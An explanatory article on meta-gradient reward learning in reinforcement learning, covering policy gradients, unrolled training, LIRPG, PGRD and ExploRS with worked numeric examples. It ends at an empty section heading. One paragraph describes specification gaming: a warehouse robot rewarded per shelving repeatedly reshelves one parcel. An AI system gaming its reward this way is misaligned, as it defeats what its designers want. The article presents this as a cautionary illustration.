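# Learning reward functions by differentiating through training

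## What it means to differentiate through training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it changes its behavior to increase its total reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats the field as a general framework for making a sequence of decisions when outcomes are uncertain and consequences are delayed. Game-playing programs, walking robots and the later stages of language-model training all use reinforcement learning.

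A video game comes with a reward, its score, but for most tasks a designer writes a reward formula by hand, trains an agent on it, looks at what the agent does, and then adjusts the formula. Differentiating through training automates the adjusting. It treats the whole of training as one long calculation that starts from the reward formula and ends with a score for the trained agent. The designer can then use calculus to work out how a small change to the formula would change the final score. The standard technique by which software computes exact derivatives of other software is called automatic differentiation, and the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) traces the ideas behind it to the 1950s.

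### Rewards, policies and the policy gradient

A policy is the rule by which an agent acts. In most modern systems it is a neural network that takes in the current state s and returns a probability for each possible action a, written π(a|s). The weights of that network are the policy parameters, θ. One run from start to finish is a trajectory, τ, and the total reward along it is the return, R(τ), usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Chance enters through both the policy and the world, so the quantity to raise is the average return:

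J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

Gradient ascent raises J in small steps. The gradient ∇J lists, for every weight, how fast J would change if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves the weights a short way along the gradient, θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where α is the step size, then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

The hard part is getting ∇J at all. The return comes out of a game, or a robot's surroundings, and nobody has a formula for those that one could differentiate. The policy gradient goes around the problem. Write the average return as a sum over trajectories, each weighted by its probability p(τ). Changing θ does not change the return of a given trajectory, only how likely that trajectory is. Since ∇p = p∇log p,

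∇J = Σ R(τ)∇p(τ) = Σ p(τ)R(τ)∇log p(τ) = E[R(τ)∇log p(τ)]

This is an average again, so running the policy many times gives an estimate of it. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's action probabilities and the world's responses. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and every term that belongs to the world drops out, because it does not contain θ. What remains is

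∇J = E[R(τ) × Σ ∇log π(a|s)]

with the sum running over the actions in the trajectory. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the score-function estimator, after the statistician's name for ∇log π. It is a gradient estimate made from sampled choices and their scores, with no derivative of the process that produced the scores. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named the resulting family of algorithms REINFORCE and proved that their average update never points against the gradient of expected reward. With one common step size, it points exactly along it. The same derivation underlies reinforcement learning for language models, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out.

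A small example shows how the estimator works and why it is noisy. An agent presses the left of two buttons with probability p. The left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0, so the average reward is p and its true slope is 1. At p = 0.25, the estimator returns 4 when the agent presses left and 0 when it presses right. These samples average to the correct slope, but none is close to it. Practitioners reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from the reward, which leaves the average estimate unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. With a baseline of 0.75, both presses return exactly 1. The best constant baseline is an average that gives more weight to actions with a large score function, as Liu explains in the course notes *2. Policy Gradients*, so it can differ from the average reward, which is 0.25 here. Baselines do not remove all the noise in real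 problems, and high variance is the usual complaint about policy gradients.

Liu also warns against running automatic differentiation through the sampled actions and rewards as though they were smooth functions. Programmers usually treat the samples as constants and differentiate a stand-in formula whose gradient equals the estimate above.

### Inner training and the outer loop

The policy gradient takes the reward as given, but the reward formula can have adjustable numbers of its own, called the reward parameters η. There might be only one, such as the penalty for dropping a box, or a million, such as the weights of a second neural network that maps a situation to a reward. Inner training trains the policy on this learned reward in the ordinary way. When it ends, an outcome measure V scores the trained policy. The outer loop then changes η so that the next round of inner training ends with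 a higher V.

A designer could choose η without calculus by trying a hundred values and keeping the best, as people do when tuning training settings. But a full training run then gives only a single number. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) puts the practical limit of derivative-free search at 10 to 20 settings. A derivative gives one number per setting from the same run, so it becomes more informative as the number of settings grows. The derivative of V with respect to η, taken through inner training, is called the meta-gradient.

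Much later work starts from the algorithm in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018). It updates θ on one batch of experience, tests the new θ on a fresh batch, and differentiates the test result with respect to the settings used in the update. These settings are the discount factor and a related number that controls how far the agent relies on its own predictions of future reward. Both change what the agent is maximizing, though neither is a reward formula. In one toy problem, a learner had to predict returns along a chain of ten steps, where a dependable reward of 0.1 alternated with pure noise. The algorithm could set a separate discount for each state, and it learned high values at the dependable steps and low ones at the noisy steps, which cuts the noise out of the return.

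The method has barely changed since. In *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Choi and Hong (2026) take one training step on one batch of data, score the resulting policy on another batch, and use the chain rule to differentiate that score with respect to the coefficient that shaped the step.

### Carrying the derivative backward

With more than one update, the bookkeeping needs some care. Let s(t) be everything that the training program carries from one update to the next: the policy parameters, plus any running averages that the optimizer keeps. One update is a function h, so that

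s(t+1) = h(s(t), η)

and after T updates the outcome is V(s(T)). Writing out all T updates as a single calculation is called unrolling. The reward parameters appear in every one of them. A nudge to η therefore changes s(1) directly, and changes s(2) both directly and by way of s(1), and so on down the line.

The tidy way to untangle this is to start at the end. Let a(t) be the derivative of V with respect to s(t): how much the final outcome would change if someone reached into the run after t updates and nudged the state. At the end of training that is just the slope of the outcome measure,

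a(T) = ∂V/∂s(T)

An earlier state can affect V only through the state that follows it, so the chain rule gives

a(t) = a(t+1) × ∂h/∂s, evaluated at s(t)

This is the reverse recurrence, and repeating it carries the derivative back from the last update to the first. On the way, each update makes its own contribution to the derivative for η, because η entered that update directly. The contribution is a(t+1) × ∂h/∂η, again evaluated at s(t). Adding them up gives the whole meta-gradient:

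dV/dη = Σ a(t+1) × ∂h/∂η, for t = 0 to T−1

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, use this sum for training settings of any kind, from learning rates to the choice of data. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, derive it differently, by treating each update as a constraint in an optimization problem. They also point out that it has the same structure as backpropagation through time, the usual way of training networks that process sequences.

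If an update is plain gradient ascent on a learned objective, then h(θ, η) = θ + α∇J(θ, η), where the gradient is with respect to θ. So ∂h/∂η is α times the rate at which that gradient changes with η, and it measures how the update to the weights changes when the reward changes. This is a second derivative. As a matrix, it has a row for every weight and a column for every reward parameter. The backward pass needs only the product of that matrix with a(t+1), which automatic differentiation can compute without forming the full matrix. Maclaurin and colleagues note that the time for the backward pass therefore grows in proportion to the number of updates, as the time for training does.

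### A training run with two updates

A policy with one parameter, θ, is enough to show the whole mechanism. The learned reward is −½(θ−η)², which is highest when θ = η. The outcome measure is −½(θ₂−2)², so the designer wants the policy to end at θ₂ = 2. The learner starts at θ₀ = 0 and makes two updates with a step size of 0.5.

The slope of the learned reward with respect to θ is η−θ. Each update is therefore

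h(θ, η) = θ + 0.5(η−θ) = 0.5θ + 0.5η

which moves θ half of the remaining way toward η. Both derivatives of h are easy to read off: ∂h/∂θ = 0.5 and ∂h/∂η = 0.5.

With η starting at 1, training gives θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = 0.75. The policy is 1.25 short of 2, so the outcome is −½(1.25)² = −0.78125.

Now run backward:

- The slope of the outcome at the end is a(2) = 2 − 0.75 = 1.25.
- The second update contributes 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 to the derivative for η.
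- Carrying the slope back through the second update gives a(1) = 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625.
- The first update contributes 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.3125.

The total is 0.625 + 0.3125 = 0.9375. This closely matches a direct check, in which raising η from 1 to 1.01 moves θ₂ to 0.7575 and increases the outcome by about 0.00935, or 0.935 per unit of η.

The derivative is positive, so the outer loop should raise η. With an outer step size of 1, η goes from 1 to 1.94, then 2.35, then 2.53, and converges to about 2.67. The designer wants the policy to end at 2, but two updates take θ only three quarters of the way from 0 to η. Since θ₂ = 0.75η, reaching 2 requires η = 2/0.75 ≈ 2.67. The learned reward therefore peaks above 2, by exactly enough to compensate for the short training.

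So the outer loop does not look for the reward that best describes the designer's goal. It looks for the reward that produces the best result from this learner, from this starting point, in this number of steps. (Train for longer on η = 2.67 and the policy sails past 2.)

### Forward mode, reverse mode and the memory bill

The same derivative can also travel forward, alongside training. Let Z(t) be the derivative of the state s(t) with respect to η. The starting state does not depend on the reward, so Z(0) = 0, and after that

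Z(t+1) = ∂h/∂s × Z(t) + ∂h/∂η

In the example, Z goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75, and multiplying the last value by the final slope gives 0.75 × 1.25 = 0.9375. Forward and reverse mode always agree, up to rounding, because they multiply the same factors in a different order.

The order greatly affects the amount of computation. Z needs a column for each of the m reward parameters, so each forward step takes roughly m times the work. The reverse recurrence keeps only one list, the same length as the state, regardless of m. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) recommends forward mode for functions with more outputs than inputs and reverse mode for functions with more inputs than outputs. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the same advice for derivatives with respect to training settings. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*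 reports timings for both modes on a physics formula with a single output. With one input, computing the derivative took 1.3 times as long as computing the formula itself in forward mode and 1.5 times as long in reverse mode. With 50 inputs, it took 7.7 times as long in forward mode and about twice as long in reverse mode.

A training run has one output that matters, V. If the only settings are a learning rate and a momentum term, as in Franceschi and colleagues' example, forward mode takes little computation and needs little more memory than training does. It also provides a running derivative after every update, so the outer loop can adjust the settings before training finishes. For a reward network with a million weights, forward mode would multiply the computation by roughly a million, so reverse mode is the only realistic choice of the two.

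Reverse mode needs a lot of memory. The factors ∂h/∂s and ∂h/∂η depend on the state of training at step t, and the backward pass needs them in the reverse of the order in which training produced them. (The two-update example is a rare exception, because its quadratic reward makes both factors 0.5 for every θ.) The simplest solution is to store every state. Maclaurin and colleagues describe a network whose weights take up about a gigabyte and are updated tens of thousands of times, so storing every state would take tens of terabytes. According to Engstrom and colleagues, even a toy model of handwritten digits would need terabytes if the software recorded every operation. Published methods reduce memory use by recomputing states instead of storing them or, as in *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis* (2026), by mixing forward and reverse mode.

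A cruder way to reduce computation is truncation, which means differentiating through only some of the updates and ignoring the rest. Keeping just the last update in the example gives 0.625 instead of 0.9375, which has the right sign and two thirds of the size. Xu and colleagues ran the forward recurrence but replaced the computationally demanding factor that multiplies Z(t) with a fixed number μ between 0 and 1. They remark that μ = 0, which counts only the latest update, may often be enough. In the example, μ = 0 gives 0.625 and μ = 1 overshoots at 1.25. Only μ = 0.5 is exact, because the true factor happens to be 0.5. According to the survey *Meta-Policy Gradients*, keeping few updates biases the estimate, while keeping many can make the estimate noisy and the computation hard to fit in memory.

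### The analogy, and what it needs

The likeness to ordinary deep learning can now be put precisely. Reward parameters stand to the outcome as weights stand to a loss. In an ordinary network, backpropagation computes how the loss changes with each weight, and the optimizer moves the weights to lower it. In the outer loop, the same procedure computes how the outcome changes with each reward parameter, and the optimizer moves the reward parameters to raise it. The other parts line up too:

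| Training a network | Learning a reward through training |
|---|---|
| Weights | Reward parameters η |
| One layer | One update of inner training |
| Activations passed between layers | Policy parameters θ passed between updates |
| Loss, to lower | Outcome measure V, to raise |

The training process most closely resembles a recurrent network, because every update uses the same reward parameters η, just as a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step. The policy parameters, which ordinary training aims to produce, are intermediate values in this computation.

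The likeness holds only if every step from η to V is differentiable and η varies continuously. A reward written as a computer program does not qualify, because code cannot vary continuously. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) gives this as a reason for using a score-function estimator in the outer loop instead. The outcome measure must also have a derivative. In reinforcement learning, V is typically an average return with no explicit formula, so the slope a(T) that starts the backward pass is itself a noisy policy gradient.

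Chance also has to be handled inside the training run. Engstrom and colleagues hold it fixed by using the same data in the same order, with the same random choices, every time, so training becomes an ordinary function with an ordinary derivative. This is harder with an agent that gathers its own data, because a new reward leads to a new policy, which visits different situations. The derivative then has to account for the change in the data, which it does through the sampling correction.

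The computation must also stay stable. The backward pass multiplies the slope by ∂h/∂s once per update. That factor was 0.5 in the example, so a hundred updates would shrink the slope by a factor of about 10³⁰. If it were 1.5, they would multiply the slope by about 4 × 10¹⁷.

Finally, the outcome measure V must be trustworthy, because the chain rule gives the derivative of V whether or not V is a good measure. The choice of measure affects results even in small systems. Cho and colleagues changed only the score their method used to judge each trial update of the acting policy. Across fifteen simulated control tasks, the average result was 83.0 with their own score and 78.8 with a simpler one that measured the predicted gain in value.

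The reason for this last condition is specification risk, the risk that the objective a system is trained on differs from what its designers want. Suppose a warehouse's owners want a robot to clear the delivery bay, and they reward it for every parcel it puts on a shelf. Taking a parcel down and putting it back earns as much as shelving a new one, and is probably quicker. If the outcome measure counts the parcels left in the bay at closing time, a robot that reshelves one parcel all day scores badly, and the meta-gradient can be used to change the reward to discourage this. But if the outcome measure counts placements on shelves, the same robot scores very well, and the outer loop will adjust the reward to encourage more reshelving.

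## Learning a bonus reward through one policy update

The shortest training run to differentiate through is a single policy update. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) used this case in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, which introduced the algorithm LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient). To their knowledge, it was the first algorithm to use gradients to learn a reward function for an agent that was itself learning by policy gradient from complex inputs such as screen images. LIRPG adds an intrinsic reward, computed by a neural network, to the reward that defines the task, such as a game's score. The policy trains on the sum of the two, while the outer loop adjusts the reward network to increase only the task reward.

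An agent that already receives the right reward can do better when a second reward is added, and the explanation for this predates LIRPG by almost a decade.

### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined an optimal reward function for a particular agent, a set of environments and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole lifetime. The optimal reward is the candidate that gives the highest average fitness when the agent learns from it in environments drawn from the set. The definition doesn't require this reward to resemble the fitness function, which serves as the outcome measure.

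Their main example is an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness goes up by one for every time step on which the agent is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave one number to each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and ran the agent for 75,000 steps. The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry only, and positive values whenever the agent had just eaten. It therefore penalized thirst, although thirst does not count toward fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on hunger had such a penalty, and fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. Some reward functions made not being thirsty so attractive that the agent neglected food.

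An agent with unlimited time and memory would learn that drinking leads to food, but a limited agent benefits from a direct reward for drinking. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues also concluded that there is no sharp computational distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. Rewarded behaviors differ in how directly they lead to success, and eating leads to it more directly than drinking does.

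Exhaustive search works for four numbers on a coarse grid. It is hopeless for a neural network.

### Differentiating through a planner

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) replaced the search with gradient ascent. Its algorithm, PGRD (Policy Gradient for Reward Design), applies to an agent that plans. At every step, the agent uses a model of the world to look d steps ahead, adds up the reward it expects, and gives each action a score Q. It then picks an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. The reward parameters therefore determine the policy through the planner, so one can treat them as policy parameters.

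The derivative has two factors. The first is the change in the designer's return as the action probabilities change, which is an ordinary policy gradient. The second is the change in the action probabilities as the reward changes, which requires differentiating the planner. A planner computes an action's score as its immediate reward plus the discounted score of the best action that could follow. The derivative of that score is the derivative of the immediate reward plus the discounted derivative for the best following action, averaged over the possible next situations. The program can therefore compute derivatives by the same recursion it uses to plan. The derivative does not exist where two actions tie for best, but ties occur for only a negligible share of reward parameter values, and Sorg and colleagues proved that PGRD converges if it avoids them.

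One test of the method used a simulated bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. A worm is never more than six steps away, so a bird that planned six steps ahead had no relevant limitation and gained nothing from adapting its reward. Birds with shorter planning horizons did significantly better with an adapted reward than with the designer's. The optimal reward framework predicts both results. In another test, the bird's model of the world left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, but the learned reward eventually made up for the bad model at every planning depth.

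Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) extended the method to planners that sample possible futures instead of examining them all. In all of this work, PGRD learns only the reward, and the agent's planning procedure stays fixed. Most reinforcement learning agents instead change their policy from experience, so the reward affects their behavior through the training updates.

### The algorithm, line by line

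LIRPG starts with one episode played by the current policy. For each step t, let Gex(t) be the discounted task reward from that step to the end of the episode, and Gin(t) the discounted intrinsic reward over the same stretch. The policy takes a normal policy-gradient step on the weighted sum:

θ′ = θ + α Σ [Gex(t) + λGin(t)] ∇log π(a(t)|s(t); θ)

Here λ sets the weight of the intrinsic reward, and the sum runs over the steps of the episode.

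The outcome measure is Jex, the average task return of the updated policy. The reward parameters η affect it only through θ′, so the chain rule gives

dJex/dη = ∇Jex(θ′) × dθ′/dη

To get the last factor, differentiate the update. The old weights θ were in place before the update, so the algorithm treats them as constants. The task return does not contain η either. Only the intrinsic part remains:

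dθ′/dη = αλ Σ ∇log π(a(t)|s(t); θ) × dGin(t)/dη

In general, this factor is a mixed second derivative. In LIRPG it splits into a product of two first derivatives, because the reward multiplies the score function in the update. Backpropagation through the policy network gives one, and backpropagation through the reward network gives the other.

The factor ∇Jex(θ′) is a policy gradient on the task reward alone, evaluated at the new weights. Estimating it properly takes a second episode, played by the updated policy. To save data, Zheng and colleagues reuse the first episode and correct for the mismatch with importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution so that they stand in for samples from another. An action that the new policy chooses twice as often as the old one counts double. Multiplying each term by the ratio of the two probabilities, and using π∇log π = ∇π, gives

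∇Jex(θ′) ≈ Σ Gex(t) ∇π(a(t)|s(t); θ′) / π(a(t)|s(t); θ)

The reward parameters then move a step of size β along the product of the two factors, θ′ becomes the new θ, and the cycle repeats.

A reviewer of *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) asked, in the reviews NIPS published, whether the division could make the gradient too large. It could if the old policy almost never chose an action that the new one favors. But the two policies are nearly the same after a single small step, and the implementation also caps the size of the gradient. The correction is still incomplete because it adjusts for the probability of each action but not for the probability of reaching the situation where the agent took it, though this error is also small when the step is small.

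### Which rewards go up

The product becomes easier to read when the terms are grouped by the step at which the agent receives each intrinsic reward. A reward at step i counts toward the return of step i and of every earlier step. It therefore pushes the policy weights in the direction

v(i) = αλ Σ γ^(i−t) ∇log π(a(t)|s(t); θ), for t = 0 to i

which makes the actions leading up to it more likely. The meta-gradient is then

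dJex/dη = Σ [∇Jex(θ′) · v(i)] × dr(i)/dη

where r(i) is the intrinsic reward at step i and the dot marks an inner product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree. So a step's intrinsic reward rises when the policy change it causes points the same way as the change that raises task reward. It falls when the two point in opposite directions, and it stays put when they are unrelated.

In the two-button example, pressing left earns a reward of 1 and pressing right earns 0. The agent presses left with probability p = 0.25. A single weight θ controls p through a logistic function, so ∇log π is 0.75 for a left press and −0.25 for a right press. The slope of the expected task reward with respect to θ is p(1−p) = 0.1875. Each button also has its own adjustable bonus. A bonus for left raises θ, which raises the expected task reward, and a bonus for right lowers both. For a small step,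 the average meta-gradient is 0.035αλ for the left bonus and −0.035αλ for the right one.

In a problem this simple, the learned reward only amplifies the task reward, and a larger step size would work as well. The learned reward is more useful when the task reward arrives late, because the reward network can reward a good action as soon as the agent takes it.

Reusing the episode biases the bonus update, as the same example shows. Suppose the agent makes one press and LIRPG uses it for both factors. After a right press, the task return is 0, so neither bonus changes. After a left press, the left bonus rises by 0.75 × 0.75 × αλ. On average, the left bonus rises by 0.14αλ and the right bonus doesn't change, so the gap between them grows twice as fast as it should. Importance sampling cannot correct this, because the error comes from multiplying two estimates that depend on the same random press.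 Sampling a fresh episode removes the error, while a larger batch only reduces it (the Atari agents used 80 steps per update).

### Atari games and simulated robots

Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games, with the change in game score as the task reward. The underlying learner was A2C (advantage actor-critic), a policy-gradient method that trains a second network to predict returns and uses the predictions as a baseline. The reward network had nearly the same architecture as the policy network, but it output a number between −1 and 1 for each action. They trained each agent five times per game, for 50 million time steps each time.

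The experiments compared LIRPG with three baselines. The first was plain A2C with its default settings. The second added a live bonus, a small constant reward for every step survived, which makes it a strong baseline in shooting games. The third instead added a count-based bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching screens it has rarely seen. LIRPG beat plain A2C on all 15 games, by more than ten percent on nine of them, measured in human-normalized scores. It beat the live bonus on all but SpaceInvaders and Asterix, and it matched or beat the count-based bonus on every game.

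The methods were not tuned equally, however. For each game, the researchers tried six values of λ and four values of another weight in the reward module's training, and plotted the best result from up to 24 combinations. Plain A2C had a single setting. For the live bonus, they tried four values on two games and used the best one for every game, and for the count-based bonus they took the settings from earlier work. If the intrinsic reward had no effect, and the 24 results and the A2C result differed only by chance, the best of the 24 would beat A2C with probability 24/25 in any one game, and in all 15 games with probability 0.96¹⁵, or about 54 percent. Beating A2C in all 15 games is therefore weak evidence that the intrinsic reward helps. The large gains are better evidence, although picking the best result inflates them too. Rerunning the chosen settings with new random seeds would have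 shown by how much.

The choice of games also favored improvement, and a NIPS reviewer asked how the researchers chose them. According to the paper, they picked as many games as their computers could handle from those where A2C did well but did not learn so fast that there was little room for improvement. That is a reasonable way to find a difference, but it does not show how often LIRPG would help on games in general.

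The tests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, are cleaner. The task was to move five simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. The agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. To make the problem harder, the researchers withheld the task reward and delivered the accumulated total every 10, 20 or 40 steps. They used the same LIRPG settings for every body but chose the best value of the live bonus for each. With a delay of 20 steps and ten runs per body, LIRPG significantly improved on PPO for four of the five bodies. It did worse than PPO on the fifth, the four-legged Ant, and the paper doesn't explain why, as another reviewer complained.

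The clearest evidence of what the reward network had learned comes from a further experiment, in which the researchers trained the policy on the intrinsic reward alone, so the task reward affected the policy only through the reward network. The policy did about as well as with both rewards on three of the five bodies, worse on Hopper, and better on HalfCheetah. The network had evidently learned much of the task, because a live bonus does not favor moving forward and so could not have produced these results.

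### A reward for the next update only

One reviewer called the derivation of the reward update "hardly convincing", without giving a reason. The derivation is sound as a derivative through one policy update, but its weakness is that it leaves out the reward's effect on later updates. LIRPG therefore gives an exploration bonus no credit for benefits that appear only after hundreds of updates.

*Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) makes the omission explicit. Its method learns how much a hand-written bonus should count in each situation. The basic version treats the old policy weights θ as constants, as LIRPG does, even though earlier values of the reward parameters helped produce them. An incremental version accounts for this by carrying a running derivative of θ with respect to the reward parameters from one update to the next. This is the forward recurrence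 described earlier, which LIRPG truncates to the latest update. The incremental version still leaves out the sampling correction.

A reward tuned to the next update also has to keep changing as the agent improves. Rajendran, Lewis and colleagues (2020) showed this in *How Should an Agent Practice?* by adapting LIRPG to agents that alternate between matches, which count, and practice, which has no task reward. In one test, an agent carries trash along a corridor to a bin at the right-hand end and must return to the left for more. The researchers held the policy fixed at two points in training and let the practice reward settle. At the start, the reward was higher toward the right, with or without trash. After 200 matches, the agent could reliably deliver one load, and the reward was now highest for arriving at the left-hand end without trash, which was the part of the task it had yet to learn.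 Learning a single reward for a whole training run instead requires an outer loop that spans many updates.

### Updating the reward from rollouts

LIRPG needs the gradient of the policy network, which ties it to policy-gradient agents. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removes that requirement in a method called ExploRS, short for Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping. The trick is to differentiate through a simple stand-in for the learner. The stand-in keeps a separate weight for every pair of situation and action, takes one policy-gradient step, and looks only at immediate intrinsic reward. For this learner the two factors of the meta-gradient collapse into a short formula. Up to a constant, the reward parameters move along

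E[μ(s,a) × A(s,a) × d/dη (r(s,a) − r̄(s))]

The average is over the situations and actions that the policy encounters, and μ(s,a) is how often each pair occurs. The advantage A(s,a) is how much more task reward the action earns than the policy's average choice in that situation. The last factor compares the action's intrinsic reward with r̄(s), the average intrinsic reward in that situation.

The formula expresses the same alignment of gradients without containing any gradients. Actions that do better than average on the task get a higher intrinsic reward relative to the alternatives, and common actions count for more. In the two-button example, the formula raises the left bonus and lowers the right one by equal amounts, as the exact calculation did. A program can estimate it from rollouts, which are recorded runs of the policy, and the policy's action probabilities. The method therefore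 also works for Q-learning, which learns action values and has no policy gradient. However, the derivative now describes the stand-in, so if the real learner responds to rewards very differently, the formula will not reflect that.

ExploRS also addresses a problem that it shares with LIRPG. If the agent never earns any task reward, every return in the meta-gradient is zero and the reward network gets no signal, just as a right press taught the bonuses nothing. Devidze adds a second bonus that is large for rarely visited situations and shrinks with the number of visits. A theorem about a simplified learner shows what each part contributes. The agent starts partway along a chain, with a reward n₁ steps to the right and n₂ useless steps to the left. For n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40, the bounds on the time needed to learn the best policy are:

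| Reward used in training | Time steps to learn the best policy |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | At least 524,288 on average |
| With learned reward | At least 524,288 on average |
| With exploration bonus | 1,240 |
| With both | At most 62 |

The exploration bonus finds the reward, and the learned reward then keeps the agent from wandering off to explore the rest of the chain.

On three small navigation tasks, the combination learned faster than either part alone. The version of LIRPG Devidze tested was a variant of the ExploRS formula with a longer horizon and did not compute the original meta-gradient, so the comparison with LIRPG is less informative than it looks.

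One result is relevant to learned rewards in general. In a task where the agent had to fetch the correct key before going to a goal, Devidze added a reward of 0.01 for reaching the goal without that key. Three methods that learned a reward but had no exploration bonus then did worse than training on the task reward alone. This may be because the formula measures advantage under the current policy. When an agent has found only the small reward, the actions leading to it look better than average, so the outer loop raises the intrinsic reward for those actions.

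## Random data and discrete steps that automatic differentiation skips

LIRPG differentiates through only one update, and the agent collects the data for that update before the reward can influence them, so it needs no sampling correction. The data for the second and later updates do depend on the reward, and automatic differentiation omits this effect unless the programmer adds it.

### Why a record of the arithmetic is not enough

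Automatic differentiation records the arithmetic a program performs and applies the chain rule to each step. To choose between two actions, a program typically draws a random number between 0 and 1 and compares it with the probability p of the first action. The comparison returns 1 or 0. A tiny change in p almost never changes the result, so the recorded derivative is zero.

*Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (Arya, Schauer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a coin that returns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average result is p, so its derivative with respect to p is 1, but the derivative of almost every individual flip is 0. The missing part comes from the rare flips that change when p does. If p rises by 0.001, one flip in a thousand goes from 0 to 1, and that jump is a thousand times larger than the change in p.

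The score-function estimator solves this problem for an ordinary policy gradient. A training run draws a new random batch for each update, so the estimator must be applied to every batch.

### The two parts of the gradient

Let D(t) be the data for update t, and θ(t) the policy parameters that collected it. The outcome measure is the average return R(τ) of a trajectory τ played by the final policy, θ(T). Written as a sum over everything that could happen during training and testing, it is

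V(η) = Σ p(D(0); θ(0)) × … × p(D(T−1); θ(T−1)) × p(τ; θ(T)) × R(τ)

For any fixed set of data, each θ(t) is an ordinary function of η, which the unrolled program computes. The product rule differentiates the probabilities one at a time, and the identity ∇p = p∇log p turns the result back into an average:

dV/dη = E[R(τ) × ∇log p(τ; θ(T)) × dθ(T)/dη] + E[R(τ) × Σ ∇log p(D(t); θ(t)) × dθ(t)/dη]

with the sum running from t = 0 to T−1. The first average is the direct part. It covers the reward's effect on the final weights when the data stay the same, and plain differentiation through the updates gives exactly this. The second average is the sampling correction, which covers the reward's effect on the data. If a certain batch tends to lead to a good final policy, the correction favors reward parameters that make such a batch more likely. The term for t = 0 is zero because the reward cannot change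 the starting weights.

*Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) derived this unbiased estimator for the related problem of finding starting weights from which a simulated robot could adapt, within a few updates, to a damaged leg or a new opponent. Its method extends MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which originally omitted the correction. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (Vuorio, Beck and colleagues, 2022) restates the estimator for any adjustable training setting and notes that most later meta-gradient algorithms also omit the correction, including those of Xu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues.

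### A bandit with two updates

A two-armed bandit, like the earlier two-button example, is small enough to calculate both parts exactly. Arm 1 gives a learned reward of η and scores 1 on the outcome measure. Arm 2 gives zero on both. The policy picks arm 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), starting from θ = 0, and makes two updates with a step size of 1, each based on one pull. A pull of arm 1 adds η(1−p) to θ, while a pull of arm 2 leaves θ unchanged because its reward is zero. The outcome is the final policy's probability of picking arm 1.

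At η = 1, the agent starts with p = 0.5. One pull of arm 1 moves θ to 0.5 and p to 0.622. A second adds 0.378, which brings θ to 0.878 and p to 0.706. Training can go four ways:

| Pulls | Probability | Final θ | Final chance of arm 1 | Slope in η with the pulls fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, arm 1 | 0.311 | 0.878 | 0.706 | 0.158 |
| Arm 1, arm 2 | 0.189 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.118 |
| Arm 2, arm 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.118 |
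| Arm 2, arm 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The slopes come from the chain rule. With one pull of arm 1, the final θ is 0.5η, which changes with η at a rate of 0.5. The chance of arm 1 changes with θ at a rate of 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235, so the slope is 0.118. With two pulls of arm 1, the final θ changes with η at a rate of 0.5 + 0.378 − 0.118 = 0.760, where the 0.118 is subtracted because a larger first step makes the second smaller. Multiplying by 0.706 × 0.294 = 0.207 gives a slope of 0.158. The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is 0.101. This is the direct part, which is all that plain differentiation computes.

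The probabilities also depend on η, but only after a first pull of arm 1. The chance of pulling arm 1 again is then 0.622, and it rises by 0.118 per unit of η. Pulling arm 1 instead of arm 2 at that point raises the final chance from 0.622 to 0.706, a gain of 0.084. Half of all runs begin with arm 1, so the sampling correction is 0.5 × 0.118 × 0.084 = 0.005. The true derivative is 0.106, so plain differentiation is about 5 percent too low, which would hardly affect an outer loop.

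### Rewards that work by changing what the agent tries

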